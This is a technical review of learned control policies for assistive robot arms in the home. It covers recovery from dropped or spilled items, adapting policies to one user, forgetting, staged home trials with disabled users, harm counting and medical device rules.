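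Preventing spills is more promising than recovering from them. Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues (2024), in *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics*, plan paths for open containers around obstacles and use a learned model to reject movements that would cause a spill. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (2026) addresses how to halt a robot without spilling what it carries. For most users, it is still simpler to serve drinks lukewarm in a lidded cup.

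### How robots learn to recover

**Demonstrations from failed states.** Zhao and colleagues put objects into a failed arrangement, such as a toppled pod, and recorded 20 human corrections for each object. Hu and colleagues had operators take over when a running policy was about to fail. The operator returned the arm to a familiar position, then completed the step and ended the run. Returning the arm is usually easier to learn than finishing the step, because many positions are good enough to restart from. With five hours of data, their robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up in 78.3% of trials, compared with 75% for an earlier system trained on about 89 hours.

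Software can also create failures. Zhao and colleagues inserted random arm movements into existing demonstrations, added a path back to the next step, and trained the policy only on that path and what followed. The policy learned to continue from many arm positions. On four simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's average success from 60.5% to 70.0%, and adding the skills for restoring objects raised it to 73.5%. In Recova, a coding agent builds a simulated copy of the robot's workstation, lets the task fail there and develops corrections. This would suit care tasks because the simulation can repeat accidents, such as a cup falling on someone's lap, any number of times.

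**Language models.** A language model can explain an error and write a new plan, but the new plan often fails too. *VLCP* (2026) describes a system in which a model rewrites the robot's control code after seeing the result of the last movement. The system recovered in 15 of the 55 runs with at least one failed grasp (27.3%), typically three replans after the miss. Diagnosis is more reliable: on two of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a failure needed a retry or a reset in 88% and 96% of cases. In a home, a wrong diagnosis could make the arm retry when it should call someone.

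**Reinforcement learning on the robot.** Peng and colleagues place the arm where it would be after a missed grasp, with the object still on the table, and let it make several attempts from the same start. An attempt scores 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a lift and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each attempt's actions more or less likely according to

A = R − R̄

where R is the attempt's score and R̄ the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all four fail, every value is zero and the robot learns nothing. These trial attempts belong over a table, with the user out of reach.

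In the main results below, the first four rows give success on whole tasks, and the last three give the share of failures the robot recovered from.

| Study | Test | Result | Drops or spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoRe | Real arm, picking and placing | 48.3% to 70.0% | Detects lost grip, but no test of objects on the floor |
| Recova | Real two-armed robots, four tasks | 77.5% to 87.5% | Fallen game tiles, no spills |
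| FLARE | Real arm, stacking and inserting blocks | 62.5% to 75.0%, and 45.0% to 55.0% | Toppled objects, no spills |
| RaC | Real two-armed robot, hanging a shirt | 78.3% | No separate test |
| VLCP | Runs with a failed grasp | 27.3% | No separate test |
| SO-101 benchmark | Real low-cost arm, π0.5 | 30.77% | No separate test |
| LIBERO-Recover | Simulated failures, six models | 0% to 57%, depending on the failure | Displaced objects, no spills |

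FoRe's gain is too large to be due to chance. Recova was tested in only 80 trials per version and FLARE in 40 per task, so part of their gains could be due to chance.

Adding recovery recordings to a policy's training data may not be enough. Four operators recorded 3,184 corrections for LIBERO-Recover. Training GR00T N1.5 on them raised its recovery rate from 17.8% to 21.2% and its success rate on normal tasks from 86.5% to 87.2%. Peng and colleagues' results support using a separate policy with an explicit trigger. A developer can add one without retraining the original policy, as *RESETTLE* (2026) does. With its recovery module, two policies each put a carrot in a pot in 19 of 20 trials.

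### What people want from a robot that has failed

*RFM-HRI* describes how 41 people, 12 of them hospital staff, fetched items from a talking crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies. Normally, the cart named the right drawer and lit it up. An operator stood beside it, supposedly to supervise, and secretly made it fail in four ways. It told people to open "the drawer" without saying which, answered three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or said it hadn't understood. Each person was meant to experience all four failures and one faultless run, in random order.

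After failures, people most often reported confusion, annoyance or frustration, and their median sense of control was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4 after successes. Over the session, they became less confused and more frustrated.

The participants then chose what the cart should have done, and could pick several responses. Of 674 choices, 63.9% were spoken responses, 32.5% were signals such as lights, and 3.6% combined the two. The most popular spoken responses were asking the person to repeat or clarify the request (74 choices), admitting and correcting the mistake (59), and naming the right drawer (45). The preference for speech may be inflated, because the paper is inconsistent about whether early participants were offered anything else. Its conclusion states that preferences varied with the type of failure, but its test found no significant difference.

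The results apply only partly to home use. The participants could open the drawers themselves, so all they needed from the cart was information. Nothing fell or spilled, and each person used the cart for a single session. Someone at home would probably still want to know what went wrong and what happens next, especially if they can't turn to look.

The most popular spoken response to a failure is to ask the user to repeat the request. This suits people who can speak easily, but repeating it could take someone who types by gaze a minute. An assistive arm should instead say what happened and offer a next step the user can accept with one signal, for example "I dropped your phone by the left wheel. Shall I call your sister?"

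## Adapting the policy to one user's home

An arm that misses the same tall mug every morning may recover each time, but a policy that grasped the mug on the first try would save the user a wait. Changing the policy takes new data and can damage skills the arm already has, and a household has few ways to notice the damage. Teams should therefore look first for fixes that don't change the policy, and keep the old version whenever they retrain.

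### What there is to adapt to

| What differs | Example | What to try before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms and objects | A dark worktop, a mug with a thin handle | Better light, a different mug |
| Wheelchair and arm mount | The arm sits 5 cm lower than on the training chair | Moving the mount and camera to match the recordings |
| Posture | The user reclines after lunch | Aiming the final approach at the measured position of the mouth |
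| Preferences | Slower, and from the left | Settings for speed and side |
| A condition that changes | Turning the head or signalling gets harder | Lower speed limits, a longer straw, a new input method |

Some of these changes take minutes. If the user starts to signal more slowly, for instance, the team can lower the speed limit near the face without retraining. The policy needs new data when the arm must move differently, for example to bring the cup around a new breathing tube.

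### From Dobb·E to current home tests

In 2023, the Dobb·E system learned each new household task on a Stretch robot in about 20 minutes in the home, with five minutes for demonstrations and fifteen for adapting the model. It built on 13 hours of recordings from 22 New York homes. In 10 other homes, it had a success rate of 81% across 109 tasks, although strong shadows and uneven demonstrations from inexperienced people caused problems.

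Members of the same group then tried to do without data from the new home. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) used a hand-held gripper with an iPhone on it to collect about 1,000 demonstrations for most of their five tasks, which included opening drawers and standing up fallen bottles. The variety of places recorded mattered more than the number of recordings. In 25 unfamiliar settings, the policies succeeded in 74.4% of attempts, and in 90% when a language model checked the pictures and the robot could retry up to ten times. Retrying that often is not acceptable when the robot is holding a cup to someone's lips, as it is when the object is a paper bag.

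Results reported in 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Amin and colleagues' VLA folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) says π0.5 had high success in real homes but gives no rate. *MolmoAct2* averaged 50.1% over eight real tasks after fine-tuning, the highest of the models compared. *SimVLA* (2026) describes policies that were trained in simulated kitchens and then handled mugs and bottles in real rooms. Only one of those rooms was in a real home, and each policy attempted each task there ten times. Even nine successes in ten runs would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%.

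For planning an installation, π0.5's 84% after fine-tuning in RoboColosseum is still the most useful figure, although it says little about drinking.

### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight of the model. π0.5 has about 3.6 billion weights, and the usual training software stores each one along with its gradient and two running averages. In 32-bit numbers, that takes about 58 GB of memory, while the graphics card that ran VoiceGuard's policies has 12 GB.

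The base model strongly affects how much data must be collected in the home. Chand and Villa Floran (2026) tuned six VLAs on simulated tasks in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* On one group of ten tasks, five of the six models reached 97% to 99% success when tuned on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, or about five per task, the same models ranged from 31% to 94%. Across the task groups, π0.5 needed two to five times fewer demonstrations than π0. Newer versions of Nvidia's GR00T often learned more slowly from few examples than an older one, although they do better without tuning. A team with 50 demonstrations should therefore not pick a model by its untuned score.

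A method that takes less computation keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, which can be deleted to restore the old policy exactly. In the common form, the software replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. For example, if W is 2,048 by 2,048, B can be 2,048 by 16 and A 16 by 2,048. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W.

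Training only the part of the model that outputs movements also saves computing, but it works badly for some models. When Chand and Villa Floran froze the vision-language part, π0.5's success on long tasks fell from 98% to 47%, while that of recent GR00T models changed by at most six percentage points. They suggest that GR00T was less affected because its makers had also kept that part largely frozen during the original training.

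Fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings can also make a policy good only at what it saw. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, counter this by averaging the weights from before and after tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Setting α = 0.5 gives both versions equal influence. The averaged policy kept more of its general skills and coped better with new objects and camera angles. Averaging needs no further training, but someone has to try several values of α on the real arm.

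### Retrieving similar demonstrations

A policy can also look up demonstrations while it runs. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, trained a policy once on pairs of recordings, one of a human hand and one of the robot doing the same task. They then froze it. To add a task, a person records it with their own hand while a headset tracks the wrist. At each step, the software finds the recorded moment most like the present one, and the policy adds a correction Δa that adapts the hand's movement to the robot:

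a_robot = a_hand + Δa

This method suits a home because a caregiver could show how the cup should travel without learning to steer an arm. Recording by hand is also about 18 times faster than steering a robot. However, the method becomes less reliable when the recorded motion is much faster or slower than the robot's. A caregiver's hand moves much faster than an arm limited to 5 cm/s, so the caregiver would have to demonstrate slowly.

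### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task and a person only marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the VLA after an initial round of fine-tuning and train two small networks on top of it. One, the critic, learns from the marks to estimate Q, the value of a given action chunk. The other picks the chunk a that makes

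−Q(a) + β‖a − ã‖²

as small as possible, where ã is the chunk the VLA proposed. A large β keeps the arm close to the VLA's own plan. They applied this only to the hardest seconds of each task, such as pushing in a plug.

Amin and colleagues instead retrain the whole VLA on demonstrations, the robot's attempts and expert corrections. A separate network estimates how far each moment is from success, and the software uses the estimates to label every action as better or worse than expected. The policy learns from both kinds of action, and at home the software prompts it to produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate.

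In Xu and colleagues' cable test, the arm learned to press on the connector and wiggle it, which no demonstration had shown. If success is judged only by whether the spoon reached the mouth, an attempt that pressed past the teeth would also count as a success. Training must therefore not be able to change the program that limits speed and force.

| Method | New data per task | Computing per task | Result |
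|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100 steered demonstrations in RoboColosseum | About 24 GPU-hours for one large model | 84% on average over five tasks |
| Fine-tuning and averaging, Yadav and colleagues | 50 to 100 steered demonstrations | One fine-tuning run | About 40% higher success in new conditions than earlier methods |
| *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* | 10 demonstrations by hand | None | 8 of 10 and 3 of 10 on two new tasks, against 1 and 0 without retrieval |
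| Reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues | 1 to 10 hours of steered demonstrations, then 400 to 1,000 attempts | Fine-tuning, then small networks that learn while the robot runs | 20% to 65% on driving a screw |

### Who supplies the data

Recording steered demonstrations takes far longer than their running length. *PAIR* (2026) reports that one operator needed about 100 hours to record 340 demonstrations, totaling 5.7 hours, for a household robot. That is nearly 18 minutes each, counting failed and repeated attempts, so 100 demonstrations would take about 29 hours. The robot also had to drive around and work appliances, so demonstrations of a drink at a table should go faster, but allowing only two minutes per recording is optimistic.

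When the user can't steer well, other people can do parts of the work. The costs below are rough estimates from the figures above.

| Who | What they can supply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | Demonstrations by hand, putting objects back, yes-or-no marks | An hour or so for ten recordings, taken from care |
| Visiting therapist | A safe posture and approach, and a check on the caregiver's version | A paid visit whenever the posture changes |
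| Remote operator | Steered demonstrations and corrections | Up to 29 hours per 100 recordings, a stranger's view of the home, and someone there to reset the scene |
| User with a slow channel | A yes or no after each attempt | At 5 seconds each, 33 minutes for 400 attempts and 83 minutes for 1,000 |

Marking each attempt takes the user little effort, and only the user knows whether the cup felt right. But 400 attempts at two minutes each take more than 13 hours, and somebody has to put the cup back after each one. Here too, silence must not count as a yes.

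One workable arrangement is for the caregiver to demonstrate a movement by hand, the arm to replay it with a stand-in in the chair, and the user to watch the replay and accept or reject it. Moorman and colleagues have not yet reported how well caregivers teach.

### Forgetting, and the case for a frozen model

Training a policy on a new task changes weights that the old tasks also use, so the policy gets worse at the old tasks as it improves at the new one. This is called forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five real one-armed tasks in turn. Separate policies fine-tuned for each task averaged 86.9 out of 100. The single policy trained on all five in sequence averaged 31.4, and its score on the second task had fallen to zero.

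The remedy is replay, which mixes some old recordings into the new training. It raised the average to 97.2. In a further test, keeping only 2% of the recordings prevented almost all the forgetting, as long as training used them often enough.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found forgetting to be less of a problem in simulated tasks. Large models forgot much less than small ones when both used replay, and a few training steps brought back skills that seemed lost. Zhu and colleagues object that simulated tasks resemble each other and may overlap with what the models learned earlier. Without replay, however, the two studies' results are closer, with π0 losing about 70 points on one group of simulated tasks and π0.5 losing 81 on the real arm. The studies differ on how much data to keep, since the simulated models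 still lost 10 to 20 points with 2% replay but almost nothing with 20%. For a home with 100 recordings per task, keeping about 20 of each is a reasonable choice.

Some of the loss in language and image understanding happens before the arm reaches the home. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found in *Bring Back Language to Actions* that turning a vision-language model into a robot policy weakens this understanding, and they restored much of it by merging the policy's weights with the original model's.

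Others avoid the problem by never retraining the base model. Song and colleagues kept π0.5 frozen for this reason and had the user steer the arm through difficult moments, so their method doesn't work for people who can't steer. Xiao and Cossovich train a separate small policy for each pair of object and destination, so a new policy can't overwrite the others. But four objects and three destinations would need 12 policies, which takes 600 demonstrations at 50 per policy.

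For an assistive arm, the better compromise is to add a small set of model weights for each task or to keep a store of retrievable demonstrations. Both let the arm learn without changing the original model, but neither has a track record yet in tasks on the user's body.

### Making an update and going back

Whether a manufacturer needs new permission for an update is a matter for medical device rules. The practical steps are similar either way:

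1. **Save the whole working version.** This includes the failure detector's threshold, the camera position and the speed limits, because the old weights may not work with new settings.
2. **Train from the original model, with old recordings mixed in.** The retail robot in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) restarts from the pretrained model at every round of refinement. Doing the same keeps a flaw in one version's weights from passing into the next.
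3. **Retest every old task with a stand-in,** including those that nobody meant to change, and set the failure detector's threshold again.
4. **Give the new version low-risk tasks only.** For two weeks it might fetch closed bottles to the table while the old version still handles drinks.
5. **Write down beforehand when to go back.** One near miss or four failures in 20 runs could be enough. The user should also be able to go back with one signal, without giving a reason.

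Reverting to the old policy helps only if it still fits the home. If the update followed a new wheelchair, the old policy may reach for where the table used to be relative to the arm, so the fallback has to be a caregiver or a joystick.

### How many runs it takes to notice a decline

Five runs of each old task are enough to detect a collapse in performance. If a task's success rate has fallen to 20%, there is a 99% chance that at least two of the five runs will fail. If the rate is still 90%, the chance is only 8%. Across ten old tasks that all still succeed 90% of the time, though, at least one false alarm is more likely than not, so a poor result should be checked with more runs before the update is rejected.

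Smaller declines are much harder to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, a team needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

| Fall in success | Runs of each version | Time for both, at two minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
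| 90% to 50% | 17 | About 1 hour |
| 90% to 80% | 196 | About 13 hours |
| 95% to 90% | About 430 | About 29 hours |

A household can't spend 13 hours testing one task after every update. Ordinary use would supply 200 drinks in 20 days, but the user would then be the test subject. If the success rate fell to 80%, the user would experience about 20 extra failures before anyone could be sure it had dropped.

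Simulation can provide large numbers of trials. Chand and Villa Floran, for example, ran more than 550,000 simulated episodes. Simulating the old tasks is a good way to check whether an update has made the policy forget them, but a good score in simulation isn't enough to approve the update, because models often do much worse on real arms.

Pooled testing spreads the runs over many homes. Forty households doing five runs each would supply 200 runs, which would take each household ten minutes. However, runs in the same kitchen tend to succeed or fail together, so the team needs more of them. If the correlation between runs is 0.2, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 72 homes. The average can also hide a severe failure in one home. If one home in 40 falls from 90% to 20%, the pooled rate drops by less than two points. Pooling can therefore show whether a shared update is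 generally sound, but each home still needs its own five runs per task. If every home has its own added weights, the pooled result tests the training method rather than any one arm.

### Privacy of recordings made at home

Replay requires keeping old recordings of the home, and full fine-tuning usually also requires sending them to a rented server. Blurring faces for privacy is unsuitable for a drinking task if the policy needs to see the mouth.

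The adaptation method affects how easily a user can withdraw their data. Once a shared model has been trained on recordings from many homes, removing one person's data would mean retraining the model without them. If a home's data have only trained weights added for that home, or are kept in its own store of demonstrations, deleting those files removes the data's influence. The arm then also loses the skill it learned from the data, and the team should tell the user this before they decide whether to delete the data.

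Recordings with a stand-in can replace many of the replay recordings that show the user. The rest can stay on an encrypted disk in the house. The arm can record only during tasks that the user has agreed to, and show a light while it does. Caregivers and visitors also need a way to refuse to be recorded. The agreement should also name who erases the disk when the arm goes back to its supplier.

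## Running a trial in the home over weeks and months

Researchers can use test runs to check that an arm still works after an update, but they need months of ordinary use to learn whether a household keeps using it. Most home trials of assistive arms have lasted days and involved one or two people, who did most of the steering themselves. A trial of a learned policy should run longer, and the researchers should gradually reduce their help.

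### The PR2 robot, remotely and in one home

*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes tests of the PR2, a person-sized robot with wheels and two arms. Fifteen people, most of them unable to lift either hand against gravity, steered a PR2 in Atlanta over the internet from around the United States. They used devices they already owned, such as trackballs, head trackers and, in one case, an eye tracker. After about 72 minutes of practice, they averaged 17 points with the robot on a 57-point clinical test of reaching and grasping, compared with a median of 3 using their own arms. Twelve of them brought a drinking straw to a mannequin's mouth without help, taking 29 minutes on average. The median response was neutral on whether they would prefer the robot to a human caregiver.

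The home study had one participant, Henry Evans, who had helped design the controls. Since a brainstem stroke in 2002, he has been unable to speak or to move much more than his head and left thumb. In September 2016, he used a PR2 at home for 22.5 hours over seven days and carried out 59 tasks. He fed himself yogurt at about one bite every five minutes. In the most successful use, which the designers hadn't planned, he had the robot hold a hairbrush and a towel beside his head so that he could scratch himself and wipe his mouth without calling anyone, once for about two and a half hours.

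Two researchers lived in the house, watched every session, managed the robot's power cord, and engaged its safety stop between sessions. Evans's wife and main caregiver, Jane, had learned to drive the robot by joystick but never did so that week. Grice and Kemp didn't consider the hardware robust enough for longer use.

### Three summers with Stretch

*Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders* (Ranganeni, 2024) describes the longest series of stays. A Stretch spent eleven weeks in the Evans home over three summers, in stays of one or two weeks. An occupational therapist was there each summer, and an engineer joined her from the second summer on. The therapist describes the first summer in Nguyen's *Summer Research on In-Home Use by Henry Evans*.

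*Robots for Humanity* (Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also describes the last three weeks, with the Stretch RE2. Evans steered with a head tracker and a mouse button, and the robot could drive itself to a place he clicked on a map. He ate soft cubed food from a skewer that slides back when something presses on it, scratched itches, towed a laundry basket and won at poker. He also played with his three-year-old granddaughter for the first time, and preferred full manual control around her. Many tasks depended on tools the team had made, such as a rotating card holder and a larger light switch.

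Ranganeni describes the tasks and the changes to the controls but doesn't count attempts or failures, so the account doesn't show how reliably Evans could do them. The team also had unusual expertise, since Ranganeni led the work on the controls as a consultant to Hello Robot, the robot's maker (UW CREATE, 2024). A household with ordinary technical support might be able to do less with the same robot.

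### Seven days of steering by head

In August 2023, Evans tested a motion sensor that converts head tilt into robot speed (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Independence in the Home*). He wore it on a chin strap, which he had suggested because it stays in place during spasms. He completed all 17 tasks, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or the scene. Each day he used the robot to move his blanket, wipe his face and throw away the tissue, which took 47% less time on the last day than on the first. Fetching a distant can took 70% less time with software that lined up the gripper, but he did this only once with the software and once without.

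The robot sometimes moved when Evans didn't intend it to, because of a spasm, a glance around the room or drift in the sensor. He couldn't notice the drift until the robot moved. Padmanabha and colleagues say he needed no resets after the third day, but they describe one on the fifth day, when he knocked over a cup in a comparison test.

Two students lived in the house around the clock. Evans told them this was no trouble because he and Jane both come from large families, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface*. Other households may find it harder to live with two strangers.

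### Twelve days of steering by muscle signals

In the study by Yang and colleagues, a 39-year-old man with quadriplegia steered a Stretch robot through electrode sleeves. He had lived with a C5 injury for 19 years and had never had a robot at home. The team spent five days adjusting the system and seven days testing a fixed version. He did 11 tasks, and those in the final week took between about 2 and 12.5 minutes. His time to fetch a drink by manual steering fell by about 33 seconds a day during that week, so he may still have been improving when the study ended.

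Training the gesture classifier took about 30 minutes a day. A researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary. The software slowed the wheeled base near obstacles but didn't predict arm collisions. After a steering error, the arm and wrist touched the man's torso. The paper reports no injury.

### The Stretch 4 pilots

Hello Robot released Stretch 4 in May 2026. The company says the robot isn't safety-certified and doesn't yet sell it for individual use. Through *Stretch Assist*, it invites some people to steer a robot remotely and a small number to try one at home with its engineers and occupational therapist. Kemp, now the company's chief technology officer, told Wessling that the aim for the coming year is daily use over long periods. He said the company doesn't want to scale up until people are happily using the robot every day, and that it expects to need another version before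 it sells an assistive product.

It is sensible to have people use a robot daily for months before selling many of them, since otherwise buyers would be left to discover the problems. But the early reports are testimonials, with no counts of failures. In Hello Robot's *A Path to Independence*, a man with almost no movement below his shoulders describes how his Stretch feeds him by locating each bite, spearing it with a sprung fork and holding it up for him to eat. He hopes it will eventually bring him his medicine four times a day, a task in which one wrong delivery could do serious harm.

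A Stretch 4 is also in the home of Brian Marquis, a New Hampshire man with dementia, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*. The robot reminds him to eat, drink and wash, and plays exercise videos. This tests whether a family will live with the robot, but provides little evidence about its arm.

### Feeding arms and brain implants

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) had one man use a feeding arm at home for five days and ten meals. They concluded that unexpected failures will occur, and that users can overcome them if the system lets users change how much the robot does by itself. The man, Jonathan Ko, co-wrote the paper, according to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). The home study of FEAST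 by Jenamani and colleagues also lasted five days, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026).

People have also steered robot arms with brain implants. Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm* describes the first participant to do so in Neuralink's CONVOY study. The Dallas Express reports that Nick Wray, who has ALS, used the arm for three eight-hour days and drank from a cup with it. Both reports describe demonstrations rather than months of home use.

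The evidence is much stronger for speech and cursor control. The man in the study by Card and colleagues used his implant at home for nearly two years with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He used it for 3,800 hours, about 170 times as long as Evans used the PR2 in a week. A household can therefore run a complicated device on its own for that long, but a wrong word on a screen is easier to correct than a wrong movement at someone's mouth.

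### What this record says about learned policies

| Trial | Participant's earlier role | Time in the home | Who moved the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2, 2016 | Helped design the controls | 7 days | User |
| Stretch, three summers | Helped design the controls | 11 weeks | User |
| Head-worn sensor, 2023 | Took part in many earlier studies | 7 days | User, with help lining up the gripper |
| Feeding arm, 2025 paper | Co-author | 5 days | Robot and user |
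| FEAST, 2025 | Two co-authors | 5 days | Robot, directed by the user |
| Muscle signals, 2026 | None with a robot at home | 12 days | User, with help lining up the gripper |

Evans accounts for about four fifths of the days in the table. He is an expert who enjoys testing robots, so his results show what a determined user can achieve rather than what a typical user would. People live with simpler arms for longer, and Yang and colleagues note that many Jaco owners get daily help from the arm.

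No one appears to have published a home trial in which a disabled person used an arm run by an end-to-end learned policy. Home trials have used learned software, but mainly to recognise objects. In the muscle-signal study, the software misidentified a two-coloured cup as its lid, which delayed the user by more than a minute. If a VLA had been controlling the arm, a similar error could have sent it to the wrong place.

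The safety record doesn't transfer to learned policies either. Evans chose each of the PR2's arm movements, which were at most 25 cm, while a learned policy continues until something stops it. The record also covers only 22.5 hours. Even if harmful events occurred at random once every 7.5 hours on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. By the same reasoning, a claim of less than one harmful event a year would need three years of use without one, for example three months in each of twelve homes.

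### Who is in the house, and who answers at night

A three-month trial should start only after the arm has passed its tests in that home and the team has worked out which parts of supervision the user can do. Researchers can then withdraw in stages:

| Period | Who is there | What the policy may do |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Nobody from the team | No robot; the caregiver keeps a diary |
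| Weeks 1 and 2 | A researcher beside the arm whenever it is on | Fetch closed bottles to the table |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | A researcher in the next room | The same, and bring a lidded drink towards the face after a "yes" |
| Weeks 5 to 12 | A caregiver at home, with a remote operator on call | Only tasks that have had no serious event |

Each stage should begin only if the previous one went well, even if the trial falls behind schedule. Researchers should log every time they help, even by moving a power cord, because the household will have to do that job later. In the last stage, the team should schedule a few days when it calls or visits only if somebody asks.

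The arm should start each night parked with its motors off. The user still needs a way to call someone, which must not depend on the robot. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a woman whose implant had a night mode for calling her caregiver, for instance when she needed airway suctioning. Over the following 11 months, she used the system 20 to 24 hours a day, mainly for such calls. The trial plan should name the person who answers each night, a substitute, and the longest acceptable wait, and the arm should stay off if nobody can arrive within that time.

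Holding a towel still, as the PR2 did for Evans, may not be a safe first task for the night, even though the arm doesn't move. A user who falls asleep could roll against the gripper, so someone would still have to move it away.

### The caregiver's work as a result

Evans believes that, however much a device helps the patient, families won't use it regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier. Otherwise, he writes in Hello Robot's *Robots for Humanity*, "they simply won't set it up". He thinks the best design needs no daily work from the caregiver. This is one man's view, but he has had more robots at home than almost anyone else. A trial can test it by recording who switches the arm on each morning and counting days when nobody does as results rather than missing data.

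The team can compare the trial with the diary kept beforehand. Suppose the arm does ten tasks a day that would each have taken the caregiver three minutes, saving 30 minutes. If setup takes 20 minutes, laying out cups and food takes 10, and two rescues take 5 minutes each, the caregiver loses 10 minutes a day. With a five-minute setup, the caregiver would gain 5 minutes a day instead. The muscle-signal system's half-hour of daily training would use up all 30 minutes saved, even if the caregiver only had to stay nearby.

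The diary should record the longest period in which nobody had to help, as well as total minutes, because two hours without interruption can be worth more to a caregiver than the same time in short breaks. Brenda Marquis told O'Brien that the robot had freed her from hours of daily work and that she could now leave her husband, Brian, at home while she shopped. This is encouraging, but it comes from one family and a robot that mostly gives reminders. A caregiver who goes out while an arm is serving drinks is still on call. The team should interview caregivers and users separately, since either may be reluctant to complain in front of the other.

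### What to log

Grice and Kemp recorded every command, the joint positions four times a second and one camera image every four seconds. Images that far apart would miss too much of what a learned policy does. An arm making 12.5 movements a second makes 50 between images, enough to tip a cup and set it upright again. The robot can instead hold the last two minutes of full video in temporary memory and save it only after a stop, an alarm or a report from the household. This also limits how much footage of the home the team keeps.

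Alongside the video, the log should include the policy version, the instruction, the failure detector's score, what the gripper held and who was in the room. Saving the random noise that each action chunk started from lets engineers reproduce a movement.

Software can't log problems it didn't detect, so the user needs one signal that means "something went wrong". A few yes-or-no questions at the end of the day, such as whether the arm touched the user unexpectedly, can catch problems the user didn't signal. Grice and Kemp reviewed their labels for each task with Evans until everyone agreed. This is worth copying because a researcher may count a task as a success when the user found it unpleasant.

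### Counting harm and near misses

The earlier trials show why the team has to define harm before the trial starts. Grice and Kemp write that their studies finished without incident, but they also report that shaving with the robot irritated Evans's skin. Here is how a longer trial might count four events from these studies:

| Event | Count it as |
|---|---|
| Shaving irritates the skin | Minor harm |
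| The arm touches the torso of someone who can't feel it | Near miss, or harm if a skin check finds a mark |
| A spasm or sensor drift moves the robot | Near miss if the arm is within reach of the body |
| The robot knocks over a cup | Task failure, or near miss if the drink is hot |

Someone who doesn't work for the developer, such as the user's own therapist, should make the final classification of each event. The team should report events per 100 tasks and per hour that the arm spends near the body, because a simple total would make an unused robot look safest.

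### When to stop

The trial should suspend the policy at once after events such as an injury that needs treatment, a stop signal that fails to halt the arm, or a movement beyond the limits on speed, reach or force. The policy should restart only when an outside reviewer agrees. Until then, the user can go back to steering the arm themselves only if the fault didn't affect those limits or the stop function.

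The team can decide in advance how many near misses in a week should pause the trial. If a household averages one a week, four or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of weeks, so four is a reasonable threshold. Two near misses of the same kind should also lead to an investigation, because they probably share a cause.

The user's condition can also end a trial. If the user can't reliably produce the stop signal in a short check each morning, the arm stays parked that day. After several such days in a row, the team must find another signal or stop the trial. Either the user or the caregiver should be able to end the trial without giving a reason. A caregiver may find it hard to say they want the trial to end if the user loves the robot, which is another reason to ask the two of them separately.

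### When the study takes the robot away

Evans told Wessling that Stretch 4 is his "only means of interacting with my physical environment". For someone in that position, the end of a study is a loss, especially if the trial went well. The user may not be able to buy a replacement, since Stretch 4 costs $29,950 and Hello Robot doesn't yet sell it for individual use.

The family should keep all its paid care hours during the trial, even if the arm makes some of them seem unnecessary, because carers whose hours are cut may have taken other work by the time the robot leaves.

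Leaving the robot in the home after the trial is kinder than removing it only if somebody maintains it. A learned policy must be retested when the furniture, the wheelchair or the user's body changes, and a household can't do this alone. If the funding covers repairs but not retesting, the team could disable the policy and leave an arm that the user steers. Tools that work without the robot, such as an enlarged light switch, can stay either way.

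The consent form should state the trial's end date, who pays for repairs after that date, and whether the user can keep the robot. The team should go through these points again a month before the end. The caregiver can keep the diary for two more weeks after the robot is gone to show how much of the work comes back.

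## Meeting medical device rules when the policy changes

A home trial ends with one version of the policy, but a company that sells the arm will keep changing the policy. Medical device law determines which changes need outside review before they reach users. In the United States, an arm like the Jaco can receive most updates without this review. In the European Union, whether an update needs review depends mainly on the arm's device class.

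### How the United States classes an assistive arm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I has the lightest rules, class II adds requirements such as specific tests, and class III devices need full approval. Many devices need a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

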